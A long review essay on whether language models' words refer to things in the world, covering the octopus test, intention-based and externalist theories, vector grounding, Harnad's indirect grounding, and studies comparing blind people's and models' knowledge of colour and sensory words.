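
The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. In their best-known argument, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and after listening long enough it can predict how B will answer A. One day the octopus cuts the cable and begins to answer A in B's place.

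At first A notices nothing, because small talk mostly follows familiar patterns. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the instructions and asks how B's turned out. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can pass for B by congratulating A on the idea. Finally a bear attacks A, who asks how to use some sticks in self-defence. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything except other signals.

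Their argument depends on two definitions. Form is the observable marks or sounds of a language. Meaning is the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which usually concerns something outside language. The cable carries only forms. If A reminisces about Paris, the octopus can learn that "Paris" often appears near "France" and "café", but those words are also forms, so on this view it never connects the word "Paris" to the city.

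Part of the octopus argument is now out of date. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that current models often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. In their version of the story, the octopus therefore answers both castaways, who might never notice. Much like Searle in his Chinese room, it gives faultless answers that intuitively mean nothing to it.

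Without the failed prediction, the argument needs the premise that text contains only relations between forms. That premise is open to doubt. A sent the word "coconut" because there were coconuts on the island, so the signals depended on coconuts even though the octopus never saw one.

### Does a word need an intention behind it?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, mean their title literally. Their argument has two premises:

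1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models do not have those intentions and beliefs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. In their example, a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes she is looking at an animal, but everybody else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment, and they naturally suppose that this is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention to talk about an animal helped determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

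Names seem to work the same way. A woman who writes "I spent a week in Paris" may have been in the French capital or in Paris, Texas, and the name presumably refers to the one she had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to pronouns and words such as "tall". A five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall is tall for his age but short for a human being, and in their view the speaker's intention determines which comparison applies.

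These cases show at most that intentions select among meanings that a word already has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach their general conclusion by adding that marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and that infinitely many possible languages could give meanings to the same marks and sounds. "Boot" refers to footwear in Canadian English but can refer to the luggage space of a car in British English, so a speaker has to connect the word to one set of conventions. She cannot do this by intention alone, because an audience in Toronto could not recognise that she meant the luggage space. But they argue that without any intention, nothing connects the word to one language instead of another.

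These intentions need not be conscious, and the speaker need not be able to describe them. Sita intends to refer to the animal in the sense that a thought containing her concept of the animal, not her concept of the sporting equipment, led her to say "bat". A model would need a comparable inner state, one about the French city that led it to output "Paris".

### Could a model have such an intention?

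Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that words learned from text alone cannot refer to the world, because of how models process text. Tokenisers cut text into pieces that occur often but need not be units of meaning, so this step already loses information about which units are meaningful. They also give "bat" the same number whether it means the animal or the sporting equipment. Because the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that it has no way to register that its vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, stand for language. Finally, they argue that since engineers train a model from start to finish to predict tokens, any beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and any intention it has is to predict the missing one.

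They contrast this with how Sita would explain the way from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers which train goes there and chooses words to express that memory. On their account, a model has no such memories. It also usually generates tokens partly at random, so it may give incompatible answers when asked the same question again.

The argument about "bat" is weaker than it sounds. Each occurrence of a token starts out as the same vector, but the network then changes that vector according to the tokens around it. The vector for "Paris" will be different after "Seine" than after "Texas". This removes one reason for thinking that neither vector could be about a city, though it does not show that either is. The network's vectors are not labelled as language, but this also seems to matter little, since signals in the human optic nerve are not labelled as coming from an eye. The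 training objective determines which outputs are rewarded, but not what the network comes to represent in order to produce them.

### Why meaningless outputs would still be useful

If the outputs mean nothing, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain how people learn true things from them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across the sand accidentally leaves a trail that looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant has not said anything, but a reader will automatically treat the trail as though a competent speaker had written it, and may think of either an animal or sporting equipment. They call the meaning a reader supplies through this pretence "ersatz meaning".

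On one account, a language model's words refer to things only when a reader interprets them, but it is still useful to pretend that the words refer on their own. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model gives the bat as an example. Nothing settles what "bat" means in the output, but a reader who takes it to mean the animal learns something true and relevant, whereas the answer would be obviously false if "bat" meant a baseball bat. Similarly, a reader who asked about France will take "Paris" to mean the French city and form a true belief.

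Unlike the ant's trail, however, a model's output does not resemble English by accident. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald therefore compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the machine intends nothing, and they argue that a model's outputs can likewise derive meaning from its training texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model, unlike a photocopier, does not preserve the meaning of the original. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, including the statistics of the training text, the model would learn the same weights and give the same outputs. They conclude that the model is sensitive to statistics and not to meaning.

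It is hard to see how a community could use "Paris" for a fishing village while everything else stayed the same, because its members would presumably write different things about it, and the statistics of their text would change. Even if the case is possible, it does not settle whether a model's words refer. Someone who thinks words get their reference from their history can say that two models with identical weights use words that refer to different things, because the words came from different communities.

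### Reference through a community

That reply relies on semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this view to language models. In a version of one of its examples, a student called Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, since Kurt Gödel proved this. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Her word refers to Peano because she picked it up from people who used it for him.

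A model's "Paris" would refer to the French capital for much the same reason. People used the name for the city, others learned it from them, and some of them wrote the text that engineers later used to train the model. Bender and Koller treated the model's input as form alone. Mandelkern and Linzen object that the inputs are "strings of text with natural histories", which may be enough for reference. The ant's trail has no such history, so externalists can explain why it differs from a model's output.

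The philosopher Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that someone who learns a name inherits its reference only if she intends to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that externalism still requires intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that most speakers could not state such an intention, so it must be slight, something like a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they know of none that models cannot.

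Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention would not determine whether "Paris" refers to the city in France or the one in Texas. The rest of the conversation might, although the example of Sita's bat was meant to show that a speaker's intention can override what everyone else would assume. If a model has no intentions, no such override can occur. Kripke's aardvark example can also be read as showing that a speaker needs an intention to depart from her community's usage but not to continue it. This is not Kripke's view and would need a separate defence, but it would suit a system that mostly continues existing usage.

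Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the requirement of an intention. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that theories of reference devised for humans have features that need not apply to machines. They start from the idea that a person keeps a mental file of information under each name, and that the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information, even if much of it is false. They propose that an AI system can likewise refer to the dominant causal source of information it received in training. Most of the information a model receives with the name "Paris" comes, through many writers, from the French city.

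Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this proposal on the name "Muhammad", which belongs to millions of people. If none of them is the dominant source, the name refers to nobody. If the dominant source is the famous boxer, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. The same problem would arise if a resident of Paris, Texas, asked a model about parking in her town. Cappelen and Dever could divide the information more finely, so that information accompanying "Paris, Texas" has its own file, but something in the system would then have to keep the files separate.

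Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object more generally that not every effect represents its cause. The sun is the dominant cause of a sunburn, but a sunburn does not refer to the sun. A pure causal theory has to explain why a model's "Paris" is different.

### What the word is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of function offers an explanation of how words refer to things. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but pumping is its function, because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Millikan thinks words have functions in a similar way. People keep using the word "Paris" because enough earlier uses of it helped speakers and hearers in their dealings with the city. Sunburn is caused by the sun but has no such function, because people don't get sunburnt today as a result of anything earlier sunburns did.

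Jumbly Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to language models in *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024). He argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states that are about anything, because an utterance can draw on a language that already exists. He makes a similar argument from the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes people who know the bearer of a name from those who have only picked up the name. Parisians belong to the first group, while someone who has only heard of Paris belongs to the second, and a model might too.

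On Grindrod's account, "Paris" already refers to the city before any model outputs it, so it matters little how the model splits or encodes the word. This avoids much of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise, but it establishes only a modest kind of reference, since a parrot that has learned to say "Paris" has also copied the word from people. The account supports the claim that the model's output is about the city, but not the claim that anything inside the model is.

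### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that something inside the model is about the city. They ask how a model's vectors could be about things in the world without depending on anybody's interpretation. If the vectors could be, the model's outputs would get their meaning from its own states. Coelho Mollo and Millière revised the paper in 2025, and it appeared in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026.

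They distinguish five things that writers call grounding. The table illustrates them with "Paris".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | With "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor experience | The word and a memory of walking by the Seine |
| Communicative | The participants in a conversation | Two friends making sure that they mean the same Paris |
| Epistemic | A representation and stored knowledge | The word and a database entry on the city |
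| Relational | Representations with one another | "Paris", "capital" and "France" |
| Referential | A representation and the thing it represents | The word and the city |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding is essential to the grounding problem. A memory of the Seine and a database entry are both representations, so one can ask what makes either of them about Paris. Two friends can make sure that they mean the same city only if they can already refer to it. Harnad recognised part of this in 1990, when he conceded that an icon of a horse does not by itself mean a horse.

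Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about a thing, possibly through a long and indirect causal chain, and it must have been selected by evolution, learning or training because it carried that information. This is close to Millikan's idea about words, but they apply it to states inside the system.

Text can meet the first condition because the people who write it live in the world and respond to it. In their Brains Blog summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a model to people who learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, diagrams and other people's reports. They accept that a model differs substantially from a person because it depends on such sources for everything.

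Their main argument for the second condition concerns the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose a model often places Paris south of Lyon, and engineers reward it for correct answers. Answers are correct when they match the cities' actual locations, so training will strengthen internal states that vary with those locations. Those states then have the function of carrying information about location. If one of them later leads the model to put Paris in the south, that state misrepresents France, regardless of how anyone interprets the answer.

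Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models that have only learned to predict text. They think prediction alone can be enough in some restricted domains. A network that learns to predict the legal moves of a board game may form states that track the position of the pieces, since this helps it predict the next move, and researchers have found that such states influence the network's outputs. The case of "Paris" is less clear, because ordinary prediction training rewards a model for matching what people wrote about the city, whether or not it was true.

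Further training does not fully remove this difficulty. If the people who rate the answers share a false belief about Paris, training will reward the false answer, and a critic could say that the states selected by training track the raters' opinions and not the city. Theories of this kind have long faced a similar puzzle about frogs, which snap at both flies and small dark moving pellets, so it is unclear which of the two their visual states are about. But a pupil who learns geography from a textbook also learns its mistakes, and nobody concludes from this that all her beliefs are about the textbook.

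Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, objects that engineers also choose the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a controller that keeps an oven at a set temperature does represent temperature in a minimal way. This would fit their limited claim, which does not say that models understand anything or have minds. Their second condition requires certain states to persist in training because of the information they carry, which is possible even if nothing can go well or badly for the model. By that standard, a model could have states that are about Paris and still only map meaning, because people decided what would count as success.

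*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. This is a fair point, because much of the public interest in whether models' words refer concerns understanding. But reference would still help explain how models behave. Coelho Mollo and Millière want a theory of content to explain how a system can be in error, and to help predict what will happen when somebody alters one of its internal states. Suppose researchers altered a state that carries the location of Paris, and the model then gave a wrong distance to Lyon and a wrong route to Brussels. It would be natural to explain both errors by saying that the model now misrepresented where Paris is.

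Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that language can only produce concepts about grounding, and that another description, however refined, does not itself connect to the thing described. This is true of theories in general, but a theory can still be correct. For example, a theory of digestion can correctly describe what a stomach does without digesting anything itself.

If the two conditions are right, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A camera does not guarantee reference, because a model might learn only patterns of pixels. A robot arm does not guarantee it either if the arm merely carries out a language model's commands. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that training that combines perception with action could select for new world-involving states. They also warn that a model's states may not match human concepts. The state associated with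 "Paris", for example, might track something people have no word for, such as a mixture of the city, its reputation and the habits of travel writers.

### Does the problem arise at all?

Reto Gubelmann thinks it is a mistake to look for a link between models' words and the world. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), he traces the symbol grounding problem to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking means manipulating symbols in an inner language, and these symbols would need something to connect them to the world. In his view, the words of a natural language raise the same problem only on questionable theories of meaning. He sees no good reason to adopt those theories or to suppose that language models have an inner language, so he concludes that the problem does not apply to language models.

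Gubelmann holds that the meaning of words lies in the norms that govern how people use them, so "Paris" needs no special mechanism to connect it to the city. A speaker who says that her sister is in Paris, meaning the French capital, should also accept that her sister is in France, and other people could correct her if she denied it.

A model's outputs mostly conform to norms like these. But a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without following a rule, so conforming may not be enough to take part in a practice. Gubelmann's argument may only replace Harnad's question about models with the question of whether conforming is enough.

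### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) also appeal to norms, but for the other side of the argument, in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They draw on the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, for whom understanding a concept includes giving reasons for what one says and answering for it. Someone who writes that Paris is the capital of France, for example, may have to justify the claim. Floridi and his co-authors count this accountability, along with perception and bodily skill, among the ways people ground their words. They say that models lack all three and so circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by drawing on content that people have already grounded.

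They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies systems of objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a question to an answer. On the first route, a person in a situation h consults human-written sources and interprets them, which yields a set of propositions P_human(h). On the second, the person prompts a model and interprets its output, which yields P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

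P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if it contains nothing that the sources would not have supported. In their example, a woman asks what photosynthesis needs, and the sources yield light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. The answer "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is not, and they call this kind of failure a hallucination. The definition concerns support and not truth, so a model that repeated a mistake found in every encyclopaedia would not be hallucinating.

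People in different situations can type the same ambiguous prompt. An answer that is safe for all of them can contain only propositions that belong to P_human(h) for every situation h that could have produced the prompt. If one person asks "Where is Paris?" thinking of France and another asks it thinking of Texas, their sets may share no propositions, in which case only a refusal is safe. A refusal corresponds to the empty set, which is a subset of every set and so always counts as sound. Floridi and colleagues thus formalize a point Hattiangadi and Schoubye made with "bat", that a string of letters may not determine what it is about.

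Their claim about grounding rests on two features of the diagram. An arrow for experience runs from people to the world, but the model's route has no such arrow, and the human reader takes the last step on that route, from the output to a proposition. In their view, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but not that Paris is the capital of France. Competent speakers can go from a quoted sentence to the state of affairs that would make it true, while a model only rearranges quoted material. The model benefits from the grounding that people have done, they argue, but has none of its own.

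The mathematics clarifies the position but does not prove it. Floridi and colleagues left the experience arrow off the model's route in their diagram and assigned the final interpretation to the reader, so the diagram is not independent evidence that meaning comes only from people. Someone who agreed with Coelho Mollo and Millière would have drawn an arrow from the model's internal states to the world.

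Floridi and colleagues respond to that proposal by allowing that some internal states might track features of the world, but they hold that the tracking is parasitic on the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that people stand between the model and the world, so the two groups disagree only about whether this matters. Floridi and colleagues also accept that a person can connect her concept of Paris to the city by reading what others have written. If reading is enough for her and not for the model, she must bring something to it that the model lacks, such as experience of other cities.

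In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023), Durt, Tom Froese and Thomas Fuchs give a different account of what the model inherits. They argue that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, and that a model can capture the statistical outline of those patterns. As in Durt's account of co-text, this lets a model be fluent without understanding anything. They agree that the statistics of a text reflect meaning, but only part of it, because writing is only one part of how people use language. A model is thus likely to associate Paris with romance, fashion and pavement cafés, because people write about these more often than about the city's drains. People also rely on clichés, but they arrange familiar pieces of language in new ways, which Durt and his co-authors compare to making a collage. On this view, people refer to Paris in the course of living, travelling and talking,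 and the model reproduces the statistical patterns that this activity leaves in text.

### What Harnad thinks now

Harnad now calls the way "zebra" gets its meaning "indirect grounding", and contrasts it with direct grounding through the senses. Someone who has never been to Paris can ground the name indirectly, through a description such as "a large city on a river in France", if she has grounded enough of the words in the description.

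Harnad has openly said he is surprised by how much language models can do without direct grounding. Indirect grounding can draw on words that describe other people's experience, which accounts for some of the models' success. But he holds that words cannot also supply the direct grounding, because the learner could then only define words by other words, as in a dictionary, going from "Paris" to "river" and from "river" to "water". People who read a model's output ground the words in their own experience. Harnad thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière have missed this point.

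They would probably say that Harnad is asking for something else, since their theory concerns how a state came to carry information, whereas he asks what a system can pick out. In people the two usually go together. Lucy could not have recognised Peano in the street, but she could recognise a man, a book and a sum, so Harnad can agree with the externalists that her word "Peano" is connected to Peano.

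A variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson shows how historical theories of reference differ from Harnad's account of grounding. Imagine that an electrical fault happens to set the weights of an untrained network to exactly the values of a trained model. The two networks give the same answers about Paris. By Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, and by Coelho Mollo and Millière's, only the trained model's "Paris" has the kind of history that could make it refer to the city. For Harnad, neither network has grounded the word. Now suppose that the accidental network controls a robot that can, on its first day, recognise the river, the streets and the people and describe them correctly. If the robot could also do everything else that people do with objects, it would pass Harnad's behavioural test at once, but on a strictly historical theory its words would not yet refer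 to anything.

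## How much of word meaning do people and models learn without the senses?

Harnad's idea of indirect grounding is that someone can learn a word such as "zebra" from a description, but it leaves open how much of a language people can learn this way. Psychologists have studied this by testing people blind from birth, who learn words such as "red" and "sparkle" without seeing. Researchers can now ask language models some of the same questions.

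If a blind woman understands "red", then sight is not necessary for understanding it. Some other part of bodily life might be, because she can still touch, hear, smell and taste, and she has a body to move and look after. A text-only model has no senses at all, so its successes bear more directly on whether understanding words requires a body, but it is hard to say what those successes are evidence of.

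### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that explanation could never make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to describe how marigolds feel to the touch. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what blind people know about how animals look. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with animal names in Braille or print, and recruited another 35 sighted people online. Participants ordered some animals by size and height, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

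For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how often participants put the two in the same pile, and measured how well the counts for blind and sighted participants agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted participants put the polar bear with the sheep and the swan, and the pig with the flamingo, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups. The average size rankings of the two groups were nearly identical, although individual blind participants departed from them much more often than sighted ones did.

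Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not what colour they are, since birds such as crows and swans differ in colour. Blind participants did worst on colour, although sighted participants found it the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people were remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done best on it.

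This argument has a gap, because people may easily name colours when asked but still seldom mention them. Nobody needs to tell a friend that polar bears are white. Some psychologists think people learn a good deal about appearance from which words tend to occur together. If so, colour may be hard for blind people to learn about simply because ordinary talk contains little about it.

A second experiment from the same laboratory separated knowing an object's colour from knowing how colour works. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 blind and 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as the usual colour of a banana, whereas practically all of the sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries,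 or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and were less sure about two books. The two groups also made similar judgements about objects on an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders use for power. Because these objects were invented, the sighted participants could not have remembered their colours.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, but many colours would be useful for only one object in each pair. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with the average of a sighted reference group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. In both groups, the estimates closely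 followed separate ratings of how much the colours would help the object do its job. One sighted participant explained that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant explained that such books are for children and that colours attract children's attention.

These results are strong evidence against Locke's view, but blind people's knowledge does have limits. A 2025 study of gesture and description, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, found that blind and sighted people share a great deal of knowledge but differ in fine detail, especially about animals. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites another example from the 2019 experiment, in which both groups judged elephants to be larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

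People can therefore learn much of what they know about visible things without sight. The experiments cannot show that a body is unnecessary, because every participant had one. A blind child can hold a strawberry, and she can learn from her own experience what it is to want something or to make something for a purpose. Harnad could accept all of these findings as cases of indirect grounding.

### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

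Brain scans suggest that sighted people also have some knowledge of colour that does not depend on seeing. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared sighted people with people blind from birth or early life. Some brain regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in the sighted, while a region in the upper front part of the left temporal lobe supported it in both groups. *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023) places the sighted-only form in the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. A sighted person thus seems to hold the knowledge that roses are red in two forms, one derived from seeing and one from language and inference.

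An earlier brain-scanning study of 12 people blind from birth and 14 sighted people found something similar with single words. According to BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019), sighted people's brains represented "red" and "justice" in different regions, while blind people's brains represented both in the region for abstract concepts. The study's senior author, Alfonso Caramazza, said blind people know what "red" means the way everybody knows what "justice" means, from hearing and reading about it.

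The two groups share a region that supports this knowledge, so knowing a rose's colour must involve more than partly reliving the sight of a rose. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* builds a general theory on such findings, in which a system derived from language exists alongside the sensory ones. But knowledge that does not depend on vision may still depend on the body, since the language behind it may itself depend on touch, movement and feeling.

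The two forms also seem to depend on each other. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* reports on 33 stroke patients. Damage to the nerve fibres connecting a language region with the visual cortex was associated with weaker traces of colour knowledge in the visual cortex and poorer performance on questions about colour. Problems in early visual processing did not explain the effect. This evidence is stronger than a scan of healthy people because it concerns what people lose when a connection fails. It suggests that even the knowledge sighted people get from seeing relies partly on language.

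### Does understanding a sentence engage the motor system?

Embodied theories of language hold that people understand verbs such as "kick" partly by reactivating the systems they use to perform the action. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* reviews the usual evidence, which is that language about actions activates the motor cortex and speeds up movements that fit its meaning.

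The best-known result of the second type is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, answering by moving a hand towards or away from the body to reach a button. They answered faster when their movement matched the one in the sentence, such as towards the body for "open the drawer" or away from it for "close the drawer". The effect also appeared for sentences about transferring something that isn't physical, such as someone telling you a story, which suggested that even fairly abstract meanings might use the motor system.

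In 2022, a group led by Richard Morey published a replication of one version of the experiment, run in 18 laboratories. The researchers had fixed their methods and analysis in advance, and Glenberg and Kaschak took part. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate of its size was essentially zero. This is much better evidence than the original experiment, so citing the effect as proof that understanding needs a body is no longer justified.

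The replication does not bear on the brain scans, but they are harder to interpret than they first appear. A woman who has already understood "kick" might then imagine kicking, which would activate her motor cortex even though it had contributed nothing to her understanding. The paper on vision-related verbs follows Markus Ostarek and Roberto Bottini in distinguishing activity that is necessary for understanding, activity that helps but is not necessary, and activity that does not help. Most of the evidence is correlational and fits any of these. Only the first would show that a being unable to act could not fully understand action verbs.

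### How closely do models' ratings match people's?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, asked two models to rate 4,442 English words that people had rated in two earlier surveys. The models received the same instructions as the people, and the researchers averaged each model's ratings over four runs. Seven of the ratings, such as how pleasant a word is and how easily one can imagine what it refers to, were not directly about the senses. Six concerned the senses, including touch and the sense of one's own inner state, and five concerned parts of the body. For example, people had rated how much they experience flowers through smell and through actions of the hand.

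The models were GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from 2023. The table gives the correlations between their ratings and people's.

| What was rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory ratings (median of 7) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and motor ratings (median of 11) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How far people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How far people experience it with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

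Both models agreed with people at above 0.90 on whether words were pleasant or unpleasant. On some sensory ratings, a single run of GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other, but not for hearing, smell or most parts of the body. These figures come from the preprint. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 has the same general finding, that models match people well on non-sensory ratings and less well on sensory and motor ones. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcomed the study as a way to separate what language contributes to concepts from what the senses contribute.

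OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues tested whether this explained its better results. They calculated how closely each of the 18 ratings is tied to vision in people. GPT-4 had improved most on the ratings with the closest ties, with a correlation of 0.77, and the pattern weakened when they replaced vision with a sense less related to it. They concluded that adding even one sense can make a model's concepts more like people's, including, to some extent, concepts of how things feel to touch.

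This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and OpenAI has disclosed few of them. GPT-4 also came to match human ratings for taste, which are almost unrelated to the human ratings for vision, so something other than images must have helped. In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues compared how GPT models and people judge the similarity of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations, and found that training on images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage in visual judgements. Hauptman's group even treats the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as a text-only model, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's description unless the two groups used different versions.

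It is also unclear whether GPT-3.5 lacked the information or was merely bad at the task. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later study in which models gave considerably better sensory and motor ratings after further training on some of the human ratings. This training may have taught them new facts about smell and movement, but it may equally have taught them how to use a rating scale to express what they had already learned from text.

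The wording of the sensory questions causes a further problem. The survey asks people how much they themselves experience something by sight or smell, and a model can answer only by predicting what people would say. A blind participant answering honestly would presumably give a rainbow the lowest rating for sight. Her rating would differ from sighted people's because it described her own experience, so the difference would not show that she had misunderstood the word.

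Researchers have since tested newer models on a different task. *The Grounding Gap* (May 2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, this time with 21 models, including leading commercial systems and openly available ones. For abstract nouns, people mention bodily sensations, social situations and feelings surprisingly often. The models' lists differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. The gap between people and models has therefore not disappeared as models have improved, but the study did not test how well the newer ones would rate Xu's 4,442 words.

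### Colour and space inside text-trained models

Other studies look at how a model arranges words internally rather than at the ratings it outputs. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colour words' vectors, in several models of the period trained only on text, with the distances between the colours themselves in a standard colour space, where distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two sets of distances matched better than chance, with "red" nearer to "orange" than to "blue", for example. The match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

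In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick asked how much help a model trained on text would need to connect its words to something outside language. They described simple grids and colours to GPT-2 and GPT-3 using only numbers and symbols, and gave a few examples labelled with words such as "left". GPT-3, the largest model, could often apply direction and colour words that were not in the examples. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied Llama 2, a model from Meta trained on text. They found that a simple formula could recover a place's approximate latitude and longitude from the vectors inside the model when it processed the place's name.

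More recent studies qualify these results. Hauptman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Qiawen Liu, Jeroen van Paridon and Gary Lupyan. Modern models gave the same colours for objects as sighted people, but smaller models sometimes called bananas green. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, so the unusual colour may appear more often in text. Blind people did not make this mistake, even when they got the colour wrong.

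Hauptman's group also gave GPT-4 their task of estimating how many colours an object has. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of blind people and with those of sighted people, lower than the correlation between the two human groups. For the difference within each pair of objects, such as book and manual, GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of blind participants (0.6) but not reliably with those of sighted ones (0.23). The estimates of blind people and the model may have drawn on some of the same evidence, since both depended on language. But the model made at least one odd error, an extremely high estimate for scrapbooking tape, and Hauptman's group leaves open whether it had learned why people make things colourful or only what they write about colourful things.

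The 2026 study of 21 models also used sparse autoencoders to examine the internal workings of Gemma, a family of open models from Google. These auxiliary networks break down a model's vectors into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found features related to the senses and movement, to inner states and to social life. The models' lists of properties still differed greatly from people's, so a model can evidently contain this kind of information without using it the way people do.

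### The Representational Alignment Hypothesis

If text, photographs and brain recordings all carry traces of one world, systems trained on them separately might arrange things in the same way. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that they do. The alignment is between embeddings, the vectors a system assigns to words, images, sounds or patterns of brain activity. A single vector means nothing alone, because training the same network twice from different random starting points gives different numbers for "cat". But the distances from the vector for "cat" to those for "kitten" and "truck" stay the same.

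Researchers measure alignment in two main ways. One is to compare the similarities within each system. They often define the similarity of two vectors u and v as the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose a text model gives similarity scores of 0.9 for cat and kitten, 0.2 for cat and truck, and 0.1 for kitten and truck, and an image model gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for pictures of the same things. The pairs are in the same order for both models, so the rank correlation is 1. The other method is to look for a simple transformation that turns one set of vectors into the other. Researchers put the text vectors in the rows of a table X and the image vectors in the rows of a table Y, then look for the rotation Q that makes XQ as close as possible to Y. If a rotation alone turns X into Y, the two systems have the same internal geometry.

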